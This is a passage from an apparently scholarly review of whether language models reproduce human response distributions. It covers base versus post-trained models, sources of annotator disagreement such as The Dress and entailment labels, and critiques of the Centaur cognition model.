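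In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without assistant training, using 59 questions about the economy from a US survey and seven target groups, such as Democrats, Protestants or the general population. They collected 100 free-text replies to each question and had another language model match each reply to a survey option. They also asked the models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table shows the total variation distance between each set of results and people's answers.

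| Model | Own answers, base | Own answers, post-trained | Percentages, base | Percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were clearly better at producing answers, and the two larger post-trained models were better at stating percentages. SimBench compares base models' own answers with post-trained models' percentages. In the same comparison here, the post-trained model did better at 14 and 32 billion parameters and worse at 7 billion, the same dependence on size that SimBench shows.

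The base models did better than the assistants, but by this measure their answers were hardly better than an even spread over the options, which would have scored 0.271. They did better by Wasserstein distance (0.42 to 0.46, against 0.58 for an even spread), because their errors mostly fell on neighbouring options. The language model that sorted the replies agreed with a human annotator only 74 percent of the time, and it couldn't use roughly a sixth of the base models' replies.

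The post-trained models' answers varied too little even at a temperature of 1.5. Two replies from a post-trained model shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as two replies from its base version. Post-trained models also roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their real size. A researcher who simulated Democrats and Republicans with an assistant would therefore find too little disagreement within each party and too much between them.

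SimBench's scores for OLMo 2 show that training on preferences can improve the percentages a model states. After the supervised stage, the model is trained to favour the answers that raters prefer. Over this stage, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 11 to 20 and the 13-billion model's rose from −21 to 9, but the 7-billion model's fell from −11 to −20. All of these scores come from stated percentages, so they don't show how the variety of the models' own answers changed.

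| Study | Source of the model's distribution | Measure | What the model predicts | Which version is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binz and colleagues | Token probabilities for both | Log loss | One person's next response | Base, nearly always |
| Shapira and colleagues, long games | Token probabilities for both | Correlation | One person's next decision | Base |
| Shapira and colleagues, single choices | Token probabilities for both | Correlation | Share choosing an option | Post-trained |
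| Hu and colleagues | Token probabilities for base, percentages for post-trained | Total variation | A group's answers | Post-trained, if large |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Free-text answers | Total variation and Wasserstein | A group's answers | Base |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Percentages | Total variation and Wasserstein | A group's answers | Post-trained, if large |

Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities for both versions on lotteries, so stated percentages can't explain why the post-trained models did better there. Binz and colleagues, whose data include many risky choices, found base models ahead in every domain. The choice of measure may explain why the results differ. Suppose 40, 60 and 80 percent of people choose the first option in three lotteries. A model that predicts 5, 50 and 95 percent correlates perfectly with them but is off by an average of 20 percentage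 points. A model that predicts 45, 65 and 70 percent has a lower correlation, 0.94, but is off by only about 7 points. A post-trained model can therefore score higher on correlation by ranking the lotteries correctly, even if its probabilities are much too extreme.

### Training methods that keep or restore variety

The most direct remedy is to train a model on many people's answers to the same question. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) did this in *Learning to vary*, using 55 short texts in which about 40 people had guessed each next word. They trained the small base model GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from Mistral. The table shows the total variation distance between each model's predictions and people's guesses on new texts.

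| Further training | GPT-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The word in the original text | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common human guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| One half of the people compared with the other | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the guesses brought Mistral's model much closer to people, but training on the most common guess alone gave about 80 percent of the improvement. Evidently, much of the original problem was that the model chose words people seldom choose. The remaining gap is larger than it looks, because the comparison between people has only about 20 answers on each side, half as many as the comparisons with models. The training also made Mistral's model worse at short factual questions, while GPT-2, which was poor at them to begin with, improved a little.

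In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small instruction-tuned Llama model on the answer shares from US opinion surveys. On questions the model had not seen, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Without this training, choosing one temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17, so making the answers less extreme could account for about half of the gain. Jo also trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. The average total variation distance on new questions fell from 0.74 to 0.67, still very far from people's answers, and the model became worse at creative writing. Both experiments started from an assistant, so they don't show whether the training restored variety that the base model had or taught the model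 something new.

*Spectrum Tuning* compares its models with base models on multiple-choice tasks outside its training data. Its models had a lower log loss in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. They picked the right option about as often as the base models in ten comparisons, more often in three and less often in two. These results suggest that post-training need not make a model worse at representing varied answers if the training data contain such answers.

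BehaviorBench scores show that the training method matters as well as the subject of the data. Huang and colleagues tested two models from the Socrates family, trained on social science surveys. Each model had two versions, one trained by imitation and the other by preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. For both models, the imitation version was closer to the human distribution on six of nine tasks, while the preference version did better on all eight tasks that involved predicting individuals. The imitation versions also scored zero on the economics contest, well below chance, probably because they had stopped giving answers in a usable form.

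Further training on people's choices can also help a model predict behavior in new experiments. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its starting model did on kinds of task it had not seen in training (d = 0.28). This improvement was larger than any of the average losses they report from ordinary post-training.

Other researchers change the reward training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability, so that common answers gain no advantage from being common. In the earlier example with three answers, this would push the model towards giving A and B half the time each. This preserves variety, but it doesn't make the model human-like unless people are also evenly divided. To match a 70/30 split, the rewards would have to be in the same ratio, which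 requires knowing how people answer.

### How far the results apply to the strongest models

Measuring the effect of post-training requires both the base and post-trained versions of a model, but companies don't release the base versions of their strongest models. The 120 pairs that Shapira and colleagues tested and the pairs in the other studies are all open models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best percentages in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, with a distance of 0.142, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its base version would have given more human-like answers.

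Some evidence suggests that the effect will appear in larger models. In bargaining, the base models' median advantage in correlation grew from 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. The gap on Psych-201 has grown with each Qwen generation. In BehaviorBench, the answers of leading closed models vary little, which also fits the pattern but could have other causes.

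But developers use different data, rewards and penalties in post-training, and they change them between generations. The trend over generations comes from one company's models, and we can't tell from it which change in training caused it. A company with a closed model could check whether the effect applies to its model by running the versions from before and after post-training on Psych-201, since the test needs only the probabilities that each version gives to the recorded responses.

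## Is human disagreement information or error?

Distributional evaluation rewards a model for reproducing the answers people gave, including some that they would later take back. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to review their own work, and they rejected at least one label on 37.6 percent of the items. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 different answers per item. Human response distributions therefore contain both mistakes and lasting differences of interpretation, and an evaluator has to decide which of them a model should match.

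### Why people give different answers

If 70 people choose A and 30 choose B, the numbers alone don't show why they disagree. The table gives six possible causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), which treats labeling as a form of measurement, provides four of the examples.

| Cause | Example | Same answer if asked again? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous item | "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could mean that the cage talks | Not always |
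| Different readings of the task | One person reports what a photograph looks like, another what it really shows | Usually |
| Different values | One person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another doesn't | Usually |
| Different knowledge | Someone without medical knowledge denies that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures | Usually |
| Mistaken reasoning | Someone counts 75 whole numbers from 25 to 100 | Usually |
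| Inattention | A tired annotator denies that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is | Usually not |

Asking people the same question again can help identify inattention, but it can't distinguish errors from opinions, because a person may repeat a misconception as reliably as a moral judgment. Stable disagreement therefore isn't just carelessness, but some of the answers may still be wrong.

### The same split can hide different states of mind

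Suppose half of a population is certain of A and the other half is certain of B. In a second population, everyone is undecided and picks at random. A survey that asks each person once finds a 50/50 split in both. If pᵢ is the chance that person i answers A, and p̄ is its average, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The first term on the right is variation within people, and the second is variation between them. The survey measures only their sum. Asking everyone twice separates the two terms, because the share of people who change their answer is twice the first term, provided they don't just repeat an answer they remember.

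| Population | Answers A | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Half certain of A, half certain of B | 50% | 100% |
| Half with a 90% chance of answering A, half with a 10% chance | 50% | 82% |
| Everyone undecided | 50% | 50% |

A model that answers A half the time has a distance of zero from all three populations. This match may be enough to predict a survey result, but not whether a new argument would change people's minds.

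The Dress photograph is closer to the first population. In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to describe its colours in their own words. Of these, 57 percent said blue and black, 30 percent said white and gold, and 11 percent said blue and brown. When 28 people were asked again three to five days later, only three changed their description. If each person had answered at random in the survey's proportions, about 16 would have changed. Memory may explain some of this consistency. Also, 45 percent of those who already knew the photograph said that its colours had switched for them at some point.

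People also picked colours from a full palette to match the dress, and their choices formed three clusters, so they weren't just using different words for the same experience. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues suggest that people unconsciously make different assumptions about the lighting. Those who assume bluish daylight discount the blue and see white and gold, while those who assume warm indoor light see blue and black. When the researchers placed the dress in a scene that made the lighting clear, most people saw the colours expected under that lighting.

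*Blue-Black or White-Gold?* notes that the dress is blue and black. "White and gold" is therefore an error if the question is about the dress's actual colors, but an accurate report if it is about what a person sees.

Karlsson and Allwood (2016), in *What Is the Correct Answer about The Dress' Colors?*, put both questions to the same 186 people.

| Question | Blue and black | White and gold | Other | No correct answer |
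|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colours do you perceive? | 80 | 78 | 28 | not offered |
| What is the correct answer? | 78 | 23 | 9 | 76 |

Of the 66 people who had seen the photograph before and perceived white and gold, 28 said that the correct answer was blue and black. If a benchmark asked only "What colour is this dress?", some people would answer with the colours they see in the photograph and others with the colours they believe the garment to be. A model could then match the spread of answers, but the match wouldn't show how people see the photograph or what they believe about the garment.

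### Is the disagreement more than noise?

Much of the evidence on stable disagreement comes from entailment tasks. Annotators read a short text and decide whether a statement about it is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 online workers per item to mark on a slider how likely a statement was to be true. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 items with an average of 39 ratings each. If people disagreed only because of random error around one answer, the ratings should form a single peak. To test this, they fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several curves to each item's ratings, then checked how well each predicted ten ratings they had set aside. Most items had only one peak, but about 20 percent had a substantial second one, and extra peaks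 generally helped to predict the ratings they had set aside. For example, people divided over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

Adding context did not reduce disagreement, though missing context seems an obvious explanation for it. In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people saw single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this experiment exploratory, partly because judging a paragraph takes more effort and may lead to more mistakes.

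Nie and colleagues used 100 labels per item to examine disagreement more closely. They screened workers with items that nearly everyone labels the same way, and hid more of these items among the real ones. Workers' accuracy on them levelled off at about 92 percent, so inattention alone would split an otherwise unanimous item about 92 to 8. One real item split 50/50 over whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety". Harder items may cause more mistakes, but carelessness is unlikely to explain an even split.

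Collecting more labels also corrected some of the earlier majority answers. The most common answer changed on 25 percent of the items from one entailment dataset and 32 percent of those from another. Nie and colleagues had picked items on which only three of five earlier annotators agreed, so the changes amount to just 4 and 5 percent of the full datasets.

Systematic disagreement can also come from a shared difficulty. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studied sentences such as "she began the book", where the reader has to supply a missing action such as reading or writing. Typically only one label was correct, but annotators disagreed because some couldn't easily imagine another scenario. Collecting 100 answers to such an item would give a precise estimate of how many people make the mistake, but their reading would still be wrong.

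*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that models should detect ambiguity in entailment items. A model could match a 50/50 split in human responses without identifying either reading of the item.

### Asking annotators to check their own answers

To separate mistakes from defensible readings, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators trained in computational linguistics label 500 entailment items and write a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 explanations without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

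| Labels counted | Different labels per item | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels their own authors still accepted | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels most of the other annotators accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Four annotators judged whether a text entails, contradicts or is neutral toward a statement. According to the text, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents; according to the statement, it can cost as much as 5 dollars. One annotator chose entailment, one chose contradiction and two chose neutral. On review, the annotators who had chosen entailment and contradiction rejected their own explanations, leaving only neutral. The total variation distance between a model that always answers "neutral" and the annotators' labels is therefore 0.50 before the review and 0 after it.

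The review can miss some mistakes and create others. An annotator with a firm misconception will approve the same mistake again, and one who sees three opposing explanations may abandon a reasonable minority view. The items also came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the error rate doesn't apply to entailment data in general. Even so, the distribution of annotators' first answers differs from that of their considered answers, and few benchmarks collect considered answers.

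### A statistical model of the sources

Chew and colleagues used these reviews to estimate how much each source contributes. In the simplest version of their model, every item has one true label, and the chance that annotator i labels item j correctly on occasion t is

P(correct) = Φ(μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ)

μⱼ represents the item's true label and βⱼ its difficulty. ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendency to be right or wrong, which could come from expertise or care, and σᵢⱼₜ covers temporary conditions such as fatigue. Φ turns the total into a probability, like the S-shaped curve in item response theory. With a logistic curve, a total of 2 gives an 88 percent chance of a correct label, and a total of 0 gives 50 percent. A less reliable annotator, with ρᵢ lower by 1, would have a 73 percent chance on the first item and a 27 percent chance on the second.

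When several answers may be valid, the model replaces μⱼ with a separate truth for each annotator:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here δᵢⱼ is the lasting difference between the annotator's interpretation and the shared one. Annotators now make an error only if they depart from their own standard. For example, an annotator who doesn't find sarcasm offensive makes no error by labeling a sarcastic remark inoffensive, but one who does find it offensive makes an error if they give it that label because they missed the sarcasm.

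The table shows how much results varied between items and between people, measured as variance in log-odds. A judge is an annotator reviewing an explanation.

| Outcome | Items | Annotators who gave the label | Judges | Annotator–judge pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | – | – |
| Annotator later rejects their own label | 0.00 | 1.41 | – | – |
| Judge accepts a label and its explanation | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.23 |

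The main source of variation in error rates depends on how errors are defined. Error rates vary more between items than between annotators if an error is a label that differs from the consensus. But if errors are labels that annotators later rejected themselves, almost all the variation is between annotators, because some rejected far more of their own labels than others did. Those who rejected more may have been more careless at first or stricter in the review.

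The pair variance in the last row shows whether some judges consistently accept some annotators' explanations more than others', as they might if they read texts similarly. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared one. This conclusion is too strong. By their formal criterion, the variances for annotators and pairs should both be much larger than the variance for items, but here both are smaller. The variance between judges is the largest, but it could mean only that some judges are more lenient. Annotators also judged their own explanations in four of the 16 pairs. With only four annotators, all of these estimates are imprecise.

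Chew and colleagues caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the conclusion about this dataset. They suggest that accuracy may suit tasks where annotators approximate one truth, while tasks with several stable interpretations call for comparing distributions, either overall or within groups of annotators.

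### Evidence from images, explanations and digits

If people disagree because a text leaves details out, showing them a photograph of the scene should reduce their disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 statements about photographs. The same five annotators judged each statement first from a caption and later from the photograph. Disagreement fell on 63 statements but rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

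Annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. With captions, it averaged 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. People were somewhat less sure of divisive items but still fairly confident, which fits a population with different views better than one in which everybody is guessing. Annotators also sometimes kept the same label but changed their reason for it. Riedler and colleagues compared explanations for the statements whose pattern of disagreement had changed. Among the 391 cases where an annotator kept the same label and the researchers could compare the reasons, the reason had changed in 157.

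Individual annotators have recognizable habits too. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to tell which of the four *VariErr NLI* annotators had written an explanation. It was right 57 percent of the time from one label and explanation, and 96 percent of the time from a group of 50, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This shows that annotators differ consistently, but not necessarily in how they interpret the texts, because a classifier that used only features of writing style, such as length and words like "might", was right 50 percent of the time.

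Disagreement can be useful even when an item has a correct answer. The correct reading of a handwritten digit is the number the writer meant, but a sloppy 4 may look like a 9. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to say "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each possible digit for a set of images, with about six people per image. They then trained small image classifiers on either soft labels, which preserve the spread of answers, or the majority label alone.

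Both kinds of training used the same new annotations, so this comparison separates the value of disagreement from the value of correcting wrong labels. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, soft labels weighted by uncertainty raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points over majority labels. Pavlovic and colleagues found a larger benefit in calibration, as the classifiers' probabilities came closer to the spread of human answers on difficult images.

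They also tested images that a neural network had made by blending two digits and that another model had labeled. People's most common answer differed from the model's label on about a third of these images. A model's uncertainty is therefore a poor substitute for human answers, even for a task as simple as reading a digit.

### Which people count?

The human distribution depends on who answers, even if every answer is sincere and careful. Different samples of people have reported quite different colours for The Dress.

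| Sample | Blue and black | White and gold | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,401 people, mostly online workers (Lafer-Sousa and colleagues) | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| 186 research volunteers in Sweden (Karlsson and Allwood) | 43% | 42% | 15% |
| 268 people in an online questionnaire | 79% | 21% | – |
| 52 observers in a vision study | 29% | 40% | 31% |

The third row comes from Chen and Sakurai, in *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision, 2017* (2017), and the fourth from *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests*. The total variation distance between the first and last samples is 0.28, whereas a random sample of 52 people would differ from the first by only about 0.07 by chance. The studies differed in their questions and screens as well as their participants, but a model that matched one sample perfectly would still do badly on another.

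Some of the difference may come from who took part. Among people who reported one of the two main colour pairs, Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that the odds of seeing white and gold rose by about 2 percent with each year of age, so a 40-year difference would roughly double them. Men's odds were about 25 percent lower than women's. A paid online sample can differ from the national population in both age and sex, and weighting can correct only for characteristics the researchers recorded.

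Screening also changes the population. About 40 percent of the workers who tried to join Nie and colleagues' entailment project failed the entry test. The test is a reasonable way to exclude careless workers, but it also excludes people who misunderstand simple instructions, and they may be among a model's future users. Removing people because they disagree with others is riskier. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 workers whose ratings differed unusually from other people's, but checked that including them didn't change the main conclusions.

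Replacing the public with experts can greatly change the answers a model is judged against, as the wide gap between online workers' and experts' scores on MMLU shows. The right group depends on the purpose. A health agency needs experts to establish whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, but it needs a national sample to learn how many people know the answer.

Respondents who secretly use AI create a different problem, because their answers don't describe people at all. If a share a of the answers comes from a model with distribution Q, and the rest follow the true human distribution P, the recorded distribution is

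M = (1 − a)P + aQ

If a model wrote a share a of the answers recorded as human, its distance from the record is (1 − a) times its true distance from people. Suppose people split 70/30 between answers A and B, and a fifth of the recorded answers come from a model that always answers A. The recorded split is 76/24, so that model's distance falls from 0.30 to 0.24, while a model that matches people perfectly is 0.06 away. If more than half of the recorded answers came from the always-A model, it would score better than the model that matches people perfectly.

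A second sample from the same website wouldn't reveal the problem if its respondents used AI as often. Easy attention checks wouldn't help either, because a capable model can pass them. Supervised interviews are safer but cost more.

### When are human mistakes worth reproducing?

Predicting human mistakes helps test writers as well as teachers, because a good multiple-choice test needs wrong options that tempt pupils who haven't understood. But which mistakes matter depends on the purpose. A teacher can correct a misconception but not a slip of the pen, while someone predicting a class's average score has to account for both.

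*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares the probabilities open models give to answer options with students' answers to 3,202 multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5 percent of their answers were correct. The researchers set the correct option aside and checked whether models gave higher probabilities to whichever of the three wrong options more students chose. For the five models they report in detail, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 when they read the probabilities of the answer letters, and between 0.13 and 0.18 when they scored the text of each option separately.

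They also looked at the questions that each model got wrong and counted how often it chose the students' most common wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors that match the most common student error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 59% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 82% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 86% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 77% | 54% |
| Guessing among the wrong options | – | 33% |

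The models clearly did better than guessing, but students are a more useful comparison. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical question on which 30, 20 and 15 percent of students choose the three wrong options. Of the students who get it wrong, 46 percent choose the most common wrong option. If real questions are similar, models may choose that option slightly too often, which would make their mistakes less varied than students' mistakes.

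The larger models' errors look slightly more typical of students, but these models also got different questions wrong than the smaller ones did. If those questions have an especially tempting wrong answer, the models' errors would match students' errors better even if their reasoning were no more like students'. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy is close to the students' average, but that doesn't show that it fails on the questions they find hard.

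Liu and colleagues suggest using small models to write wrong options for tests cheaply, since the models make many errors and about half of these match the wrong answer students choose most often. This is reasonable because a teacher can check the options before any student sees them. This overlap is a weaker basis for simulating a whole class. The models were answering the questions themselves, so the study doesn't show how well a stronger model could predict students' mistakes if asked to.

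Outside education, a patient who asks about a medicine needs the correct dose, but a manufacturer rewriting the label might want a model to predict how often people will misread the dose.

### Describing opinions and endorsing them

A survey can establish that 70 percent of a population favours A, and researchers can check that description against data. Saying that a model should favour A in 70 percent of its conversations is a judgment about how the model should behave, and a close match to the survey can't justify it.

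A serious argument for models giving opinions in proportion to the public's is that a widely used model could otherwise make minority views much less visible, even if its answers are never false. If a million people ask a model a question that divides the public 70/30, and it always gives the majority answer, none of them hear the minority answer. If they had asked a million randomly chosen people instead, about 300,000 would have heard it. The model's developers would also have chosen one side for everyone. The argument is especially persuasive for matters of taste, such as what to cook or how to end a story, where variety does little harm.

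A model that samples its answers in proportion to human responses preserves disagreement only across many users. Someone who asks once and gets a minority answer doesn't learn that most people favour another, or that anyone disagrees. The proportions also depend on the population and the date of the survey, so developers would have to choose whose opinions to reproduce. If most people in that population held a prejudice, the model would express it most of the time.

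A model can avoid some of these problems by reporting the disagreement and the main reasons on each side. In a related proposal, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that systems that interpret language should pass on information about human disagreement, so that each application can handle it as needed. For someone seeking advice, a report of the disagreement seems better than a random opinion, provided that the model doesn't invent a controversy where the evidence is clear. A researcher simulating a survey, however, needs answers in the same proportions as people give them.

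Chew and colleagues say that their framework can show the tension between consensus and pluralism but can't resolve it. Some cases are easier to resolve. Someone who asks about The Dress learns more from hearing that it is blue and black, but that many people see it as white and gold, than from a model that answers "white and gold" 30 percent of the time.

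## Does matching human answers show human-like thinking?

When a model gives the same answers as people, including the same wrong ones, the match is good evidence that it reached them in a similar way only if a different process would probably have led to different answers. Shared mistakes on unfamiliar tasks can therefore be good evidence, but mistakes that a model learned from human data are much weaker. Much of the recent debate concerns Centaur, the model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

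### The same answers from different processes

Suppose researchers survey a population on 1,000 items, store the share of people who chose each option, and write a program that draws its answers in those proportions. The program matches the human response distribution on every item, but it only looks up percentages and draws random numbers.

The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A typed conversation of limited length can go in only a finite number of ways, so Block imagined programmers who list every sensible one. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine could pass for a person, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concluded that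 intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

Nobody could build this machine, because even 100 yes/no questions have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sequences of answers, and an hour of conversation has far more. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle to show that human-like answers don't guarantee intelligence. But a real system can't store a reply to everything, so its answers to new questions are still evidence about how it works.

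In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain such a system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level the steps it takes, and the implementation level the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a program could answer the earlier question of how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100 by subtracting 25 from 100 and adding 1, while a child could count them one by one. Both compute the same thing, but with different steps and different physical parts. People who say that a model thinks like us usually mean that its steps are similar to ours, since a computer chip is obviously unlike a brain.

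### Why mistakes can reveal more than correct answers

Correct answers are weak evidence of the steps a system used, because every method that works produces them. Mistakes are more informative. For example, an answer of 75 suggests subtraction, whereas someone who loses their place while counting could be off in either direction.

Suppose 90 percent of people's wrong answers to such items are the same typical mistake, and a system with a different method would make that mistake in only a third of its wrong answers. Each time a model makes the typical mistake, the odds that it uses the human method rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ ⅓ = 2.7. Ten such mistakes multiply the odds by about 20,000, if each is independent evidence. Ten correct answers would not change the odds if both methods were equally likely to produce them.

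The best argument for comparing errors and variation across many different tasks is that a broad match to human answers is harder than accuracy to explain without human-like thinking. Any other explanation has to account for the model's correct answers and also for which items it gets wrong, which wrong answers it gives, and how its answers vary.

The argument depends on how the match came about. If developers trained a model on people's mistakes, the model would probably repeat those mistakes whatever method it used, so the factor would be close to 1 instead of 2.7. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Centaur in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They call it an "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's human-like answers with the same theory that explains people's answers.

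### What Centaur can predict

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. The experiments are written as transcripts, as they are in its successor, Psych-201. One transcript introduces two slot machines, B and C, then lists each key the participant pressed and the points they won. Centaur was trained to predict only the participants' responses, not the rest of the text.

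The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the other 10 percent. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores are equivalent to giving every recorded choice a probability of 64, 56 and 57 percent, respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

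They then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. Lower scores are better.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first experiment kept the structure of a task in Psych-101 but replaced its spaceships with magic carpets. The second added a third option to a two-option task from the training data. The cognitive model used for comparison in that experiment was weak, since guessing evenly among the three options would score 1.10. Logical reasoning was the hardest test, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left such experiments out of Psych-101.

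These results rule out a simple table of memorized answers, but not a general skill at continuing records of people's choices. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that every experiment is the same task for Centaur, which is to finish a story about someone in a psychology experiment. If so, 160 experiments exclude fewer rival explanations than they seem to. The variety still matters, though, because Centaur needs different information to predict a choice between lotteries than to predict a judgment about a logical argument.

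Helmholtz Munich, where Binz works, titled its announcement *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. That title claims much more than these results show. The paper itself presents its model, which predicts behaviour, as a first step towards a theory of cognition.

### Predicting choices without the task

Some critics removed parts of Centaur's prompt to see what its predictions depended on. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reports that Centaur could beat cognitive models even when the prompt contained no psychological task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the prompt left out the participant's earlier choices.

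Earlier choices help predict later ones because people often repeat themselves. If someone presses the same key as last time on 80 percent of trials, a program that uses only this pattern, with no information about what the keys do, scores 0.50 on a two-option task. Random guessing scores 0.69, and lower scores are better.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) changed the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best.

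| Change to the prompt | What remained | Tasks on which Centaur beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions removed | Record of every trial | 4 of 4 |
| Instructions replaced by an order always to output "J" | Record of every trial | 4 of 4 |
| Everything except the choices removed | List of keys pressed | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. But its predictions were significantly better with the original prompt in every comparison, so it made some use of the text missing from the other prompts.

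The test with the letter J is also weaker than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant will do, not to follow instructions. If a transcript shows someone repeatedly ignoring an instruction to press J, a sensible person would also predict that they will keep ignoring it. Removing the instructions leaves plenty of clues about the task. In a task about planting trees, each line describes a tree and gives the key pressed, the points won and sometimes the points the participant could have won. A reader could work out much of the task from this.

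The result from the lists of keys is harder to dismiss because it shows that a model can beat a respected cognitive model without any information about the task. A better score alone therefore doesn't establish that Centaur uses that information. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur team had not responded to questions about the study by the time the article was published. Chris Burr, an outside researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Live Science that the tests had shifted "the burden of proof" but had not refuted the wider research programme.

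### Smaller models and a partial reply

Other researchers have since tested the shortcut explanation more thoroughly. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. They removed or masked parts of the prompts in 27 experiments and tested eight of the models on the results. To put the results on a common scale, they calculated

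R = (ln k − L_changed) / (ln k − L_full)

Here k is the number of response options, ln k is the score for random guessing, and the two L terms are the model's negative log-likelihoods with the changed and full prompts. If a model scores 0.45 on a two-option task with the full prompt and 0.49 without the instructions, R is about 0.84, so the model keeps about 84 percent of its advantage over guessing.

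| Information in the prompt | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague wording in place of what participants saw and the results of their choices | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made little difference, much as Liu and Ding had found. But when phrases such as "a shape" and "some points" replaced the actual details, the models did worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models use the content of the experiments and don't rely only on earlier choices.

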